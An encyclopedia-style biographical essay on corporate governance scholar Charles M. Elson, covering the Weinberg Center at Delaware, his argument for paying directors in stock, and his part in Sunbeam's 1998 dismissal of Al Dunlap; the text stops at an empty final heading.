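# Charles M. Elson: career and work on corporate boards

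## Education, law practice and the University of Delaware

Charles M. Elson (born 1959) is an American lawyer and professor of corporate governance, which concerns who controls a company and whom they answer to. He was the first director of the University of Delaware's John L. Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance, from 2000 to 2020. He is best known for arguing that outside directors will oversee managers properly only if they own substantial stock in the company.

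Elson wrote about boards as a professor while he was sitting on them, which is much of the reason that journalists and public bodies ask for his opinion. In 2002 he testified before the US Senate on the role of Enron's board in the energy trader's collapse. Two years later *Treasury and Risk Management* magazine put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in finance for the second year running. It placed him among four academics who had applied their teaching in the marketplace, according to UDaily's *UD’s Elson among 100 most influential people in finance* (2004). UDaily is the university's own news service, and such lists mostly measure visibility, which Elson did have. The University of Delaware (2010) quoted an admirer as saying that when Elson was not teaching corporate law to his students he was teaching it to journalists and directors.

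### Boards, directors and Delaware law

A corporation's shareholders elect its board of directors. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay, and can dismiss them. It also approves large decisions such as mergers, but it does not run the business from day to day. Most boards meet only several times a year and get much of their information from the managers whose work they have to judge.

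An outside director is a board member who does not work for the company. An independent director is an outside director who also has no business, family or other tie to management that could sway their judgment. A partner in the company's law firm is an outside director but hardly independent, because the firm's fees depend on management's goodwill. Since 2003, the main American stock exchanges have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards. Elson's argument about stock ownership concerns what would motivate directors who are already independent to challenge management.

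Directors' two main legal duties are loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and care, which requires them to make decisions with reasonable information and attention. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not normally second-guess a decision that turned out badly if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. The best-known case on the limits of that protection is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had breached the duty of care by approving the company's sale at a single two-hour meeting without any documents on the price.

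In August 2000, during the Delaware center's opening week, Elson asked a panel whether shareholders "own" the company. He read out a claim by Al Dunlap, a chief executive whom Elson, as a Sunbeam director, had helped to dismiss. Dunlap had said that a company belongs to the people who invest in it and not to its employees, suppliers or community. Ned Regan, a former comptroller of New York State, answered that this was false. Shareholders own their stock, which carries certain rights, he said, but they cannot walk into the plant or tell the company how to build a car. Directors & Boards printed part of the exchange in *Whose company is it anyhow?*

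John Nash, who had headed the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for board members, said that as a director he owed his loyalty to the corporation, because shareholders would have nothing if it failed. He said his most important job was to hold the chief executive and management to account. But he was uneasy about how far this had gone. He had just read that boards had fired 802 chief executives in 1999, and he thought some institutional investors wanted immediate results.

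An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs dealings between its directors and shareholders. A company based in California or Texas but incorporated in Delaware may therefore have to defend its board's conduct before a Delaware judge. By the university president's count, about half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had incorporated in Delaware by 2000. The Weinberg Center's *About the Center* describes the state as the legal home of most of the nation's public corporations.

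Disputes over directors' conduct go first to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a trial court whose judges decide cases without a jury and hear most of the major cases in American corporate law. Its chief judge is called the chancellor. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Because the same few judges hear so many of these cases, their opinions, and even their remarks at conferences, matter to directors and lawyers across the country. This made a university center a short drive from their courtrooms clearly useful.

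### Training, practice and Stetson

Elson graduated from Harvard College in 1981 and from the University of Virginia School of Law in 1985. He then clerked for federal appeals judges J. Harvie Wilkinson III of the Fourth Circuit and Elbert Tuttle of the Eleventh. From 1986 to 1990 he was an associate at Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm, where he worked on corporate finance and mergers and acquisitions. Those were the last years of the 1980s takeover boom, when the Delaware courts were working out how a board could respond to a hostile bid.

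He left law practice in 1990 to become a professor at Stetson University College of Law in St. Petersburg, Florida. While at Stetson, he developed his case for paying directors in stock, and in 1995 he served on an NACD commission on the subject. He also began consulting for the law firm Holland & Knight that year. In 1997 *Directors & Boards*, a trade magazine for board members, published his guide to the ten most important court cases on boards, and in the spring of 2000 he took part in its special report on the legacy of *Van Gorkom*.

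Elson was a visiting professor at the University of Illinois College of Law, Cornell Law School and the University of Maryland School of Law, and a fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. NACD's *Charles Elson* also lists a fellowship at Cambridge University in 2019 and a lectureship at the University of Pennsylvania's law school in 2023.

Sources differ slightly on when Elson moved from Stetson to Delaware. The Weinberg Center's *Lawrence A. Cunningham*, a page of staff biographies that opens with the current director's, lists him at Stetson until 2001, but UDaily reports that he joined the Delaware faculty in 2000. Both may be right if he kept his Stetson post for a time after the move. He had started at Delaware by August 2000, when he was presenting panels to his students there.

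### How the center began

The idea for the center came from William Allen, chancellor of the Court of Chancery from 1985 to 1997, who wanted a neutral place to discuss governance outside the courtroom. The first money raised was for a professorship. Early in 2000, friends and colleagues of Edgar S. Woolard, the retired chairman of the chemical company DuPont, asked to endow a chair in his name, as Rock recounted in *Ed Woolard*, a profile for *Directors & Boards*. They told Woolard that he would not have to give money or help raise it, and within weeks of his agreeing they had a million dollars.

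Allen recommended Elson for the post and spoke of his wide network in business, law, finance and academia. When the magazine called Woolard a few weeks before the launch, he had not yet met Elson but knew him by reputation, and he mentioned Dunlap's dismissal with evident satisfaction. So Elson's record as a director helped him get the professorship. Because the chair was in the College of Business and Economics, later biographies call Elson a professor of finance, though he is a lawyer with no finance degree.

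The Center for Corporate Governance opened alongside the chair in August 2000, with Elson as its director. It took its present name a little over two years later. On December 12, 2002, the university announced that the John L. and Sue Ann Weinberg Foundation had pledged $2 million to endow it (UDaily, *Alfred Lerner College of Business and Economics named for former MBNA chairman*, 2002). Weinberg had been senior partner and chairman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and a director of DuPont from 1986 to 1995, overlapping with Woolard's chairmanship. According to UDaily's *John L. Weinberg* (2002), he was also instrumental in setting up the Woolard Chair. When Weinberg died in 2006, Elson thanked him for his guidance even more than for his money (UDaily, *In Memoriam John L. Weinberg*, 2006).

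The timing of the gift helped. Enron had gone bankrupt in December 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in July 2002, and people who had never thought about boards were asking what the directors had been doing. The dean of the business college said at the announcement that governance had been the central story in business for two years.

The center's aims were in some tension from the start. It presents itself as a neutral venue, and its stated aim in 2002 was to propose "sensible and progressive changes" in how companies are structured and managed. Yet Weinberg endowed it to strengthen Delaware's position as the leading state for incorporation, according to UDaily's *A vision for good governance turns 25*, and incorporations bring the state a large share of its revenue. A forum with that second aim might be slow to hear Delaware's critics, but Elson's talks suggest that he did not avoid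 the subject. In late 2016 and 2017 he spoke more than once on whether Delaware could be "dethroned", and in October 2017 he argued in a talk that government overreach might have endangered the state's revenue.

### What the center did under Elson

Elson taught an undergraduate course in advanced corporate governance, built partly around panels of executives, lawyers, judges and journalists. In November 2003, one session brought together members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, and the Delaware judiciary. UDaily, the University of Delaware's news service, called the meeting historic. The pairing mattered because Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the year before, in response to Enron and WorldCom, and federal rules were moving into areas of boardroom conduct that state law had long governed.

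In June 2010 Elson and the center won a Rockefeller Foundation grant, shared with Columbia University's business school, to set up a nonpartisan group of experts who would study the role of boards and publish recommendations (University of Delaware, 2010). The next year Elson and the IRRC Institute, which funds governance research, created a fellowship in Woolard's name. The first fellow, Ferrere, set out to examine how companies decide executive pay and to find a better way to compare a chief executive's pay with performance (University of Delaware, 2011).

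The Weinberg Center's *Speaking Engagements* logs the later years in detail, with 35 entries for Elson in 2019 alone. Many are panels at other people's conferences, but a few are events the center itself put on. At its annual symposium that February, he interviewed Indra Nooyi, the former chairman and chief executive of PepsiCo. In September, the center co-hosted a campus conference for large investors and the companies whose shares they hold, where Elson interviewed Martin Lipton, a founding partner of the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. In March 2018, he moderated a roundtable, held with the business research group The Conference Board, at which Delaware judges and lawyers gave their view of the director's job.

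Between March 2017 and August 2019, Elson taught the session on directors' legal duties at the NACD's professional course seven times, in cities from New Orleans to Seattle. Attendees came to learn the job of a board member, so teaching them was probably his most direct way to change how directors behave.

He also used the platform to promote his own causes. In May 2019 he toured British universities, including Cambridge, Leeds, Edinburgh and Manchester, to speak about Delaware and dual-class stock. Several of the lectures had the phrase "the Death of Dual Class Stock" in their titles. A company with dual-class stock issues two kinds of share, one with many more votes than the other, so founders who hold the high-vote shares can keep control while owning a small part of the business. The objection to this structure is close to his argument about directors' pay, since both concern people who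 have power over a company without a matching financial stake in it.

It is hard to establish how much difference any of this made. Bruce Weber, dean of the business college, credited Elson with giving the center a reputation for excellence and with improving governance practice, but Weber was speaking as a dean thanking a departing colleague. The log, which counts appearances, is good evidence that judges, investors and company directors were willing to come, or to have Elson come to them, but much weaker evidence that boards acted differently afterwards.

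### Retirement and succession

Elson stepped down as director in 2020, after 20 years. His last entry in the log is a webcast on July 31, 2020. He kept his professorship at the time. He still held the Woolard Chair in early 2021, and UDaily's *New director for Weinberg Center* (2021) gave him both titles that September. He has since retired from the chair. The center and the NACD both call him retired, without giving a date, and neither uses the title "emeritus". He is also not among the new emeritus professors listed in UDaily's *Faculty promotions announced*, from May 2021, but that proves little if he had not yet retired. Biographies that present him as the current director or chairholder are out of date.

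Laura Field, who chaired the finance department, ran the center for a year as interim director. Justin Klein took over on September 20, 2021. He was a corporate lawyer who had spent nine years at the SEC and 27 as a partner at the law firm Ballard Spahr, and he had been on the center's advisory board since 2015. The log has only two entries for him in 2022 and two in 2023. The contrast with 2019 suggests that much of the center's public presence had been Elson's own, although the pandemic had also reduced the number of conferences and the log may have been kept less carefully.

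Klein served a three-year term. Lawrence Cunningham, a law professor and company director who had been an undergraduate at Delaware, succeeded him on September 23, 2024, according to the Lerner College's *Lawrence “Larry” Cunningham named director of UD’s Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance* (2024). For the center's 25th anniversary in 2025, Cunningham tracked down the thesis on corporate directors that Weinberg had written at Princeton in 1948 and made it the core of a book.

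## The case for paying directors in stock

Elson argued for equity-based director pay, meaning company stock instead of cash, pensions or other benefits. *Director Compensation and the Management-Captured Board* (Elson, 1997) gives the fullest version of his argument. He wanted companies to pay outside directors mainly in restricted stock that they could not sell until they left the board, and to stop giving them anything else that might tie them to management.

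### How directors came to depend on managers

In the nineteenth century most American companies had a few large shareholders, who sat on the board to protect their investment. Courts presumed that directors served without pay. In 1899 a federal appeals court explained that directors were rewarded through the stock they owned, and in 1922 the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had no right to pay unless the shareholders, the charter or the bylaws authorized it. Many directors still found a twenty-dollar gold coin at their seat at each meeting. Some probably also profited from learning early about mergers and stock issues, which Elson counted as an unstated form of pay.

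As companies grew, they gained thousands of shareholders, none with enough stock to control the business. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means called this the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Managers ran the process by which absent shareholders vote, so in practice they picked the candidates for the board. They tended to choose bankers, lawyers and fellow executives whom they already knew and who owned little or no stock. Because these directors had no investment to protect, companies had to pay them. Berle and Means thought directors' fees were too low and suggested profit sharing, which is close to Elson's idea.

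The American Bar Association did not revise its model corporation statute to let boards set their own pay until 1953. Median yearly pay for outside directors at large manufacturing companies rose from $6,000 in 1975 to $24,000 in 1989 and $31,000 in 1995. Elson blamed part of the rise on *Van Gorkom*, the 1985 ruling on the duty of care, because companies had to offer more to people who now feared being sued. Pensions for directors spread even faster, from 8 percent of the 100 largest companies in 1981 to 69 percent in 1989.

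Elson objected to the form of this pay more than to the amount. A pension rewarded a director for staying on the board, and managers largely decided who stayed. He estimated that a director who retired at 65 on $30,000 a year might collect between $200,000 and $400,000. Consulting contracts worried him more, since managers decided which directors got them and how much they were paid. Ogden Corporation paid one director $5,000 a month for advice on "international" issues. Heinz, the food company, promised that when a director died, it would give $1 million to a charity the director had chosen.

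Elson called a board management-captured when its members owe their seats to the managers they are meant to oversee and so do not challenge them. Directors may not want to confront a friend. Many were also chief executives (63 percent, by a 1989 count), and a manager they criticized might sit on their own board and criticize them in turn. But Elson thought the fear of losing the seat mattered most, because directors would lose the fees and prestige too. He saw nothing inherently wrong with letting managers choose directors, as long as the directors then had a reason to act like owners.

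### What a director stands to lose

A small shareholding may not give a director enough financial reason to oppose the chief executive. Suppose a director earns $40,000 a year in cash, expects to serve five more years and will then get a pension worth $200,000. Losing the seat would cost the director $400,000. The director also owns $50,000 of stock, and the chief executive proposes an acquisition that would cut the share price by 20 percent. Stopping it would save the director $10,000, so if objecting means losing the seat, the director is far better off keeping quiet.

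In general, objecting pays only if

S × d > F,

where S is the value of the director's stock, d is the share of that value at risk, and F is the value of the fees and benefits that the director would lose.

Under Elson's plan, there is no pension, so F falls to $200,000. A new director who took the whole fee in restricted stock would hold $400,000 of it after ten years if the share price stayed level. The acquisition would then threaten $80,000 of the director's money, which is still less than $200,000. The director would need $1 million of stock, or 25 years of fees, to break even.

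That is too pessimistic in one way, since directors who object do not always lose their seats. But they do not always win the argument either. If p is the chance that objecting costs the seat and q is the chance that it stops the decision, the condition becomes

q × S × d > p × F.

If p is one in four, the ten-year director has an expected loss of $50,000 from speaking up. The director should speak if the objection is certain to succeed, because the expected gain is $80,000, but not if it has only an even chance, because the gain falls to $40,000. So the plan depends heavily on the size of the holding, and a yearly grant may do little in its first few years. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard Business School professor who supported the idea, suggested paying half of a director's fees in stock until the holding was worth perhaps ten times a year's pay.

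In the winter 1996 issue of *Directors & Boards*, Hoffer Kaback argued that stock might hinder better governance and that companies should pay directors in cash. Elson replied in the spring with *The director as employee of management*. He called Kaback's thesis fatally flawed, first because it ignored that the reform was a response to passive boards, which were producing excessive executive pay and poor results. This is a fair complaint about boards paid in cash, but it does not show that stock is free of dangers.

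Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried agreed with much of Elson's diagnosis but proposed a different solution. In *Pay Without Performance* (2004), they blamed high executive pay on managers' power over boards. Shareholders usually see only management's list of board candidates, because rival lists are hard to mount. Bebchuk and Fried therefore wanted to give shareholders more power, so that directors would depend on them for their seats. In terms of the example, Elson wanted to raise S, while Bebchuk and Fried wanted to lower p. Elson had said in the 1990s that passive boards still flourished even though scholars had promoted shareholder activism for years.

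### The first studies

Elson supported the plan with two studies of his own. In 1993 he compared companies that the financial community thought had overpaid their executives with companies it thought had paid them reasonably. The companies thought to have overpaid were much more likely to have directors who owned little company stock.

The 1995 study of performance drew on *Fortune* magazine's 1992 survey, which rated the reputations of 311 companies in 32 industries on eight attributes, including quality of management, financial soundness and value as a long-term investment. Elson compared 110 companies from the top and bottom of the ranking. The most admired companies were much more likely than the least admired to have outside directors with substantial stockholdings.

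This evidence is weaker than it looks. Elson assumed that an admired company was a well-monitored one, but people also admire companies whose profits and share prices have risen. A higher share price makes directors' stock worth more, so directors of a successful company could have large holdings even if they had done nothing to cause its success. Choosing companies from the two ends also tends to make a link look stronger than it is among companies in general. Elson wrote that his studies suggested a causal link, but they could not establish one.

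Elson also cited two similar studies. Stobaugh compared the nine most admired companies in the *Fortune* ranking with nine that at least three shareholder groups had targeted, and found that directors of the admired companies held much more stock. His sample was tiny, and he used the same ranking as Elson, so his result adds little independent support. David McLaughlin, a management consultant, studied 70 companies from 1988 to 1992. Shareholders earned 174 percent at the companies where outside directors held the most stock and 73 percent at those where they held the least. Returns are a better measure than reputation, but high returns also raise the value of the directors' shares.

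### The 1995 commission

In June 1995 the NACD's commission on director compensation published its report. Stobaugh chaired the commission and Elson was a member, so two of the people whose research supported the recommendations also helped write them. Another member was Al Dunlap, then chief executive of Scott Paper and later of Sunbeam.

The commission said companies should pay directors mainly or entirely in stock, and set each director a target shareholding and a deadline for reaching it. It also said companies should abolish directors' pensions and other benefits, stop hiring directors or their firms for professional services, and disclose each director's pay in full. It was especially critical of benefits that directors had to serve a number of years to earn, because directors who had not yet earned them had even more to lose from a fight with management.

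Many companies followed, and by the end of April 1996 Elson could list more than 40 with equity-based plans and more than 80 that had ended directors' pensions. Campbell Soup endorsed all of the commission's recommended practices. IBM began paying directors half in stock and half in cash, and Florida Progress began paying them three quarters in stock. Scott Paper had already switched to paying its directors entirely in stock. Its share price rose 3 percent on the day the plan became public, though one day's trading in one company proves very little.

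Some of these companies didn't use restricted stock. They gave directors options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or phantom stock, which tracks the share price without making the director a shareholder. Elson attributed the differences to tax. But they matter to his argument, because once the share price falls well below an option's fixed price, the holder has little more to lose, which makes options a poor way to make directors fear a bad decision.

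Shareholder activism, which Elson had found disappointing, helped a good deal to spread his reform. In 1995 almost 40 large companies faced shareholder proposals on directors' pensions or stock pay, which won between 20 and 50 percent of the vote. The Investor Rights Association of America, a group for small shareholders, planned more than 120 proposals for 1996. Westinghouse, NYNEX and others changed their policies, apparently in return for the group withdrawing its proposals.

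### Later tests

Elson returned to the question with Dennis Carey and Sanjai Bhagat, a finance scholar. Their 1999 paper, *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover*, covered the years 1992 to 1996. Including turnover allowed a more direct test of the argument, because profits have many causes but the board itself decides whether to dismiss a chief executive.

Other research on such decisions has mostly supported Elson. Boards removed failing chief executives sooner when the other directors held more stock, but also when more directors were independent or when the chief executive did not also chair the board. *Better Boards*, an article in Chief Executive by a supporter of director ownership, cites findings that companies whose outside directors held more stock were more likely to resist greenmail (buying out a hostile investor at a premium), restructured faster when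 in trouble, and had less excessive executive pay. These results are more convincing than reputation scores. Still, directors who own a lot of stock may differ from other directors in other ways, and some would have watched management closely however the company paid them.

More ownership is not always better. *Management Ownership and Corporate Performance*, a 1986 paper by Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, compared Fortune 500 companies using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the replacement cost of its assets. Q first rose and then fell as the board's combined holdings grew. One explanation is that people with very large holdings become hard to remove. This is only a partial objection to Elson, because the board's combined holdings include those of managers who sit on it, and few outside directors would come close to control by accumulating their fees in stock.

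A later finding is more troubling for Elson's argument. Many companies now require directors to own a minimum amount of stock, and researchers found that holdings above the minimum predicted better performance, but the required holdings did not. Stock that directors receive as pay and are not allowed to sell is closer to the required kind. Directors may also buy extra shares because they expect the company to do well, in which case the voluntary holdings would predict success without causing it. The researchers offer an explanation more favorable to Elson, which is that if each company already requires about the right amount, differences between the requirements should not predict performance. But under either explanation, it is hard to conclude that making directors take more stock will improve a company's performance.

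### Independence after Enron

Enron's collapse showed that paying directors in stock was not enough. Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued afterward that anyone close enough to managers to see what is going on cannot be objective about it. This suggested relying more on outsiders such as auditors and analysts. Elson (2004) disagreed in *Enron and the Necessity of the Objective Proximate Monitor*, arguing that directors were close to management and could also be objective if they were independent and held a meaningful amount of stock. Independence would let them see a problem clearly, and the stock would give them a reason to act on it.

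Elson listed five warnings that Enron's board had missed. The directors had twice waived the ethics code to let an officer do deals in which he had a conflict of interest. Senior insiders were selling large amounts of stock. The other three concerned Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor. Andersen also did Enron's internal audit, it billed about $27 million for consulting in a single year, and Enron had hired senior members of its finance department from the firm.

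Elson accepted that Enron's directors may have held stock, but he thought their ties to the company were the problem. Some had consulting contracts, some did business with Enron, and some ran charities that received large gifts from the company or its managers. Most would still have counted as independent under the rules of the time. Elson thought the directors were too comfortable to notice obvious problems, but he did not accuse them of dishonesty.

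This filled a gap in the earlier argument, since owning stock does not make it easier to confront a friend. But one company's failure is not enough to show that its directors' ties caused it, and boards with similar ties have avoided disaster. Objecting protects the share price in the invented example, but at a company whose accounts overstate its value, hard questions bring the price down, so even an independent director with a large holding may have less reason to ask them.

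### Peer groups and executive pay

In 1993 Elson proposed paying directors in stock as a remedy for excessive executive pay. Twenty years later, boards were commonly independent and held stock, but executive pay had kept rising. Median pay for top executives went from $2.3 million in 1992 to $7 million in 2006. In *Executive Superstars, Peer Groups, and Overcompensation*, Elson and Ferrere (2013) tried to explain why. They thought the reforms had made managers answer for poor results and had reduced the most flagrant awards, but conceded that the reforms had not stopped the general rise.

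They blamed the way boards set pay. A consultant picks a peer group, usually companies of similar size in a similar industry, and the board aims for the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile of what those companies pay. Almost no board aims below the middle, because that would suggest it had hired a below-average chief executive. So executives under the median get raises, the median goes up, and the next year's comparisons start from a higher figure. A board can do this in good faith. When one company pays extravagantly, it also pushes up pay at every company that counts it as a peer.

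Elson and Ferrere traced the practice to Milton Rock of the Hay Group, a consulting firm he joined in 1949. Hay scored jobs by their complexity so companies could compare them across towns and industries. Rock later asked top executives at his client companies to share their pay figures, and other consultants adopted the method. By the late 1990s it was widespread, though nobody had shown that it was a sound way to value a chief executive.

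Elson and Ferrere disputed the usual defense that a board must pay the going rate or lose its chief executive to a rival. They argued that most of a chief executive's value comes from knowledge of one particular company, and cited a study of 1,200 changes of chief executive between 1990 and 1998, in which only 43 companies had hired another company's sitting chief executive. The study is good evidence that such moves are rare, but it is less clear that the threat to leave is empty, since some executives may have stayed because their boards matched an outside offer.

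Others doubted that peer groups were to blame. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier had attributed the rise in pay to the growth of companies, because a slightly better chief executive is worth far more to a larger firm. Verdi (2012) and his co-authors found that when companies chose highly paid peers, the associated extra pay mostly rewarded the chief executive's talent. Todd Sirras, a pay consultant, told Compliance Week that companies did include slightly larger competitors in their peer groups, but out of aspiration, not to push pay up. This doesn't answer the point about good faith, because the median rises whatever the motive. Verdi's finding is the more serious challenge, though it concerns which peers a company picks, not the habit of paying at or above their median.

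Elson was not always equally sure how much peer groups explained. *Executive Superstars, Peer Groups and Over-Compensation* (Elson, 2012), a summary of an early draft, called benchmarking against peer groups the cause of the controversy over pay. The published article says more cautiously that benchmarking had "contributed significantly", which fits the evidence better.

Elson and Ferrere still wanted independent directors with a meaningful amount of stock, but they now treated this as a starting point. They thought such a board should compare the chief executive's pay mainly with that of others in the same company. Their example was DuPont under Woolard, who had limited the chief executive's pay to one and a half times that of the executive vice presidents. They left the figure to each board's judgment, since a fixed multiple for all companies would be as mechanical as a percentile.

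## Service on company boards

In September 1996, fifteen months after the commission on director pay issued its report, Elson joined the board of Sunbeam, a Florida maker of gas grills, blenders and electric blankets. Sunbeam paid its directors much as he had recommended, and its chief executive, Al Dunlap, had served on the commission with him. Less than two years later, Elson and the other outside directors fired Dunlap. They had missed a large accounting fraud, but some people still took the firing as proof that directors who own stock do their job.

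### Joining Sunbeam

Dunlap took over at Sunbeam in July 1996 and soon began cutting half of its 12,000 jobs. The company's big investors had wanted him so badly that they let him choose up to three directors, according to a Knowledge at Wharton review of John Byrne's book *Chainsaw*. Elson was one of the directors he brought in. Howard Kristol, a New York lawyer who had represented Dunlap in his contract talks with Sunbeam, joined the board that August. Under Elson's own account of management capture, this was an unpromising start, and the directors' stock ownership was supposed to make up for it.

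Time magazine reported that Dunlap insisted Elson buy $100,000 of Sunbeam stock with his own money so that he would think like an owner. According to Sunbeam's 1998 proxy statement (*Schedule 14A*), outside directors received no cash fees. They got 1,500 shares on joining and 1,500 more at each re-election, and the company expected each of them to buy at least 2,000 more. Elson bought 6,000 shares and received two grants, which brought his holding to 9,000 shares in February 1998.

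The $100,000 is probably a low estimate. For 6,000 shares, it works out at about $17 each, but Sunbeam's shares had passed $19 by the end of July 1996, and The Spokesman-Review gave a price of about $25 that November. At $25, his shares would have cost $150,000.

Sunbeam's plan was also looser than the one Elson had proposed. The company called the grants restricted stock, but they vested immediately, so a director could sell the shares while still on the board. Elson seems to have kept his, since Sunbeam's *Schedule 14A* (1999) lists him with 10,500 shares, equal to his earlier holding plus one more grant.

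### Dunlap's contract

Elson sat on Sunbeam's three-member compensation committee with Peter Langerman, who represented the company's largest shareholder, and Faith Whittlesey. In February 1998 the committee and the full board approved a new three-year contract for Dunlap. It gave him a salary of $2 million a year, 300,000 shares, and options to buy 3.75 million more at $36.85 each. The options lasted ten years, though he would have to wait up to two years to use some of them. Time called this one of the ten biggest option grants any company had made. The options would have been worth about $60 million at the $53 share price that Sunbeam reached in March.

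The contract also made Dunlap expensive to remove. The board could dismiss him for cause only if he willfully failed to do his job or was guilty of a felony. If it dismissed him for any other reason, it would owe him his salary until January 2001, and all his options would vest immediately. Dunlap could also leave on the same terms if the company stopped electing three directors of his choosing.

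In its report to shareholders, the committee said that stock was senior managers' only incentive beyond salary and that Dunlap had asked for a package weighted toward it. The committee also said that Sunbeam did not try to match pay at its peer companies. So the upward spiral of peer comparisons that Elson later blamed for high pay does not explain this contract, which his own committee negotiated directly with Dunlap, a celebrated chief executive.

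Shareholders approved the options on May 12, 1998, one day after Sunbeam announced a large first-quarter loss. A shareholder had already sued the company and some of its officers and directors on April 7, alleging that the option grants wasted Sunbeam's assets. According to Sunbeam's *Form 10-K/A* (1998), an amended annual report, the plaintiff dropped that claim in October and instead alleged that the defendants had failed to put adequate accounting and sales controls in place.

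### June 9 to June 13, 1998

Sunbeam had been issuing bad news since the middle of March. On April 3 it warned of a quarterly loss, and its shares fell by more than 20 percent in a day. CNNfn's *Sunbeam sees 1Q loss* (1998) reported that Dunlap told analysts investors had overreacted. On May 11 he was still forecasting a profit of $1 a share for the year. The financial weekly *Barron's*, in its June 8 issue, questioned whether the 1997 profits were real. It put the doubtful items at up to $120 million, more than the year's reported net profit of $109.4 million.

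At the board's meeting on June 9, Dunlap said about half a dozen times that he would go quietly if the directors bought out his contract. Kristol told Time that he was shocked and felt Dunlap had already left. Elson later said that Dunlap had also angered the board by blaming the poor results on a "transition year". Over the next few days the directors learned that business was much worse than Dunlap had told them, and that the glut of unsold goods in stores, which he had called an aberration, was continuing.

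On Saturday, June 13, Elson and the other outside directors met with lawyers and public relations advisers. They agreed that they had lost faith in Dunlap, contacted the remaining directors and telephoned Dunlap to say that he was fired, according to *Sunbeam Corporation, Board Member Assessing Earnings Quality (B)* (Callan and McNichols, 2004), a Stanford business school case centered on Elson's position. Elson moved to dismiss him, and the motion passed unanimously. The board refused to pay Dunlap severance, which under his contract would have included more than $5 million in salary. Langerman became chairman, and Jerry Levin, who had run the camping-equipment company Coleman before Sunbeam bought it that spring, became chief executive.

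### What Elson's stake was worth

Elson received his third grant of 1,500 shares when shareholders re-elected him on May 12.

| Date | Share price | Shares held | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 26, 1997 | $42.56 | 9,000 | $383,000 |
| March 1998 (peak) | $53.00 | 9,000 | $477,000 |
| April 3, 1998 | $34.75 | 9,000 | $313,000 |
| June 12, 1998 | $18.06 | 10,500 | $190,000 |
| Late June 1998 | $11.25 | 10,500 | $118,000 |
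| Mid-August 1998 | $6.88 | 10,500 | $72,000 |

*'Chainsaw Al' axed* (CNNfn, 1998) gives the share price for June 12, the last trading day before Dunlap was fired. By then the 9,000 shares Elson had held in March had lost about $314,000 in value. The price fell to $11.25, the figure often quoted in accounts of the affair, only after Dunlap had left.

Elson had a much stronger reason to speak up than the hypothetical director who did better by keeping quiet about a bad acquisition. He already owned $190,000 of Sunbeam stock, and five more years on the board would have earned him 7,500 shares, worth about $135,000 at the June 12 price. Even so, if opposing Dunlap had been certain to make him lose his seat, Elson would have come out ahead financially only if his opposition saved more than about 70 percent of the value of the stock he already owned.

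### Whether the stock made the difference

Elson told *Time*, "You bet I looked at the company as an owner." Ralph Ward, who edited *Corporate Board* magazine, also thought that owning stock influenced Sunbeam's directors. In InvestmentNews' *HE GAVE THEM THEIR SWORD*, he argued that Dunlap had persuaded them to take their pay in stock and buy more of it, and that when the turnaround failed they removed him within three months. One outside director told Ward that he had more money in Sunbeam than in his house. The board of General Motors, by contrast, had let market share fall for decades before it replaced its chief executive in 1992.

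The board moved quickly once it began. To their credit, directors with ties to Dunlap, including his former lawyer, voted to dismiss him. This fits Elson's view that who chose the directors matters little if they own enough stock.

But the directors also told Time that they had not considered firing Dunlap until he brought up leaving. By then their shares had been falling for three months. If large personal losses make directors confront a chief executive, these directors should have acted sooner. Dunlap might have kept his job a while longer if he had not asked for a buyout.

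By June 13, the directors also faced little risk in opposing Dunlap. All the outside directors agreed, including Langerman, who owned no Sunbeam shares himself but whose firm managed funds that held 17.5 million, about 17 percent of the company. Those shares had lost roughly $600 million in value since March. Michael Price, who ran the funds, had publicly backed Dunlap only two weeks before. Once Price changed his mind, a director with very little stock could have voted against Dunlap without much fear of losing a seat. The presence of a large, angry shareholder may explain the dismissal just as well as the directors' own holdings do.

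Sunbeam's accounts are a bigger problem for the favorable reading. In May 2001 the SEC (2001) charged Dunlap, four other former officers and a partner at Arthur Andersen, Sunbeam's auditor, with fraud. Its complaint alleged that Sunbeam's managers exaggerated the 1996 loss by setting aside too much money for future costs, then used those reserves to inflate profits in 1997. It also alleged that they booked sales that did not meet accounting rules and offered retailers discounts to buy goods earlier than they otherwise would have. According to the complaint, at least $60 million of the $189 million in pretax earnings that Sunbeam reported for 1997 came from fraud.

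Elson was on the audit committee, whose job included reviewing the financial statements and accounting controls. It met once in 1997. The committee had some excuse, because Andersen had approved the accounts, and the SEC alleged that Andersen's partner did so knowing about many of the improprieties. Directors can do little if their auditor hides what it knows. Still, one meeting a year gave the committee few chances to ask questions, even though the company claimed to have recovered remarkably fast.

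The SEC also found that negative press about the quality of Sunbeam's earnings had prompted the board's investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Sunbeam Gives the Ax to CEO 'Chainsaw Al'* reported that even after the firing, Langerman said the 1997 accounting was "accurate in all respects". So the directors removed Dunlap over his leadership and his forecasts, before they accepted that the accounts were false. Ward praised them for acting quickly because he thought the turnaround had begun to fail only that spring, a view that relied on the same accounts.

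The false profits raised Sunbeam's share price in 1997, and with it the value of Elson's holding. This gave him a strong reason to act when the price collapsed, but little reason to look for trouble before then. Dunlap's incentives were worse. The SEC alleged that he and his finance chief, Russell Kersh, could have made tens of millions of dollars by selling their Sunbeam securities if someone had bought the company at the inflated price. Elson's committee had approved a contract that increased Dunlap's financial interest in the share price.

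### After Dunlap

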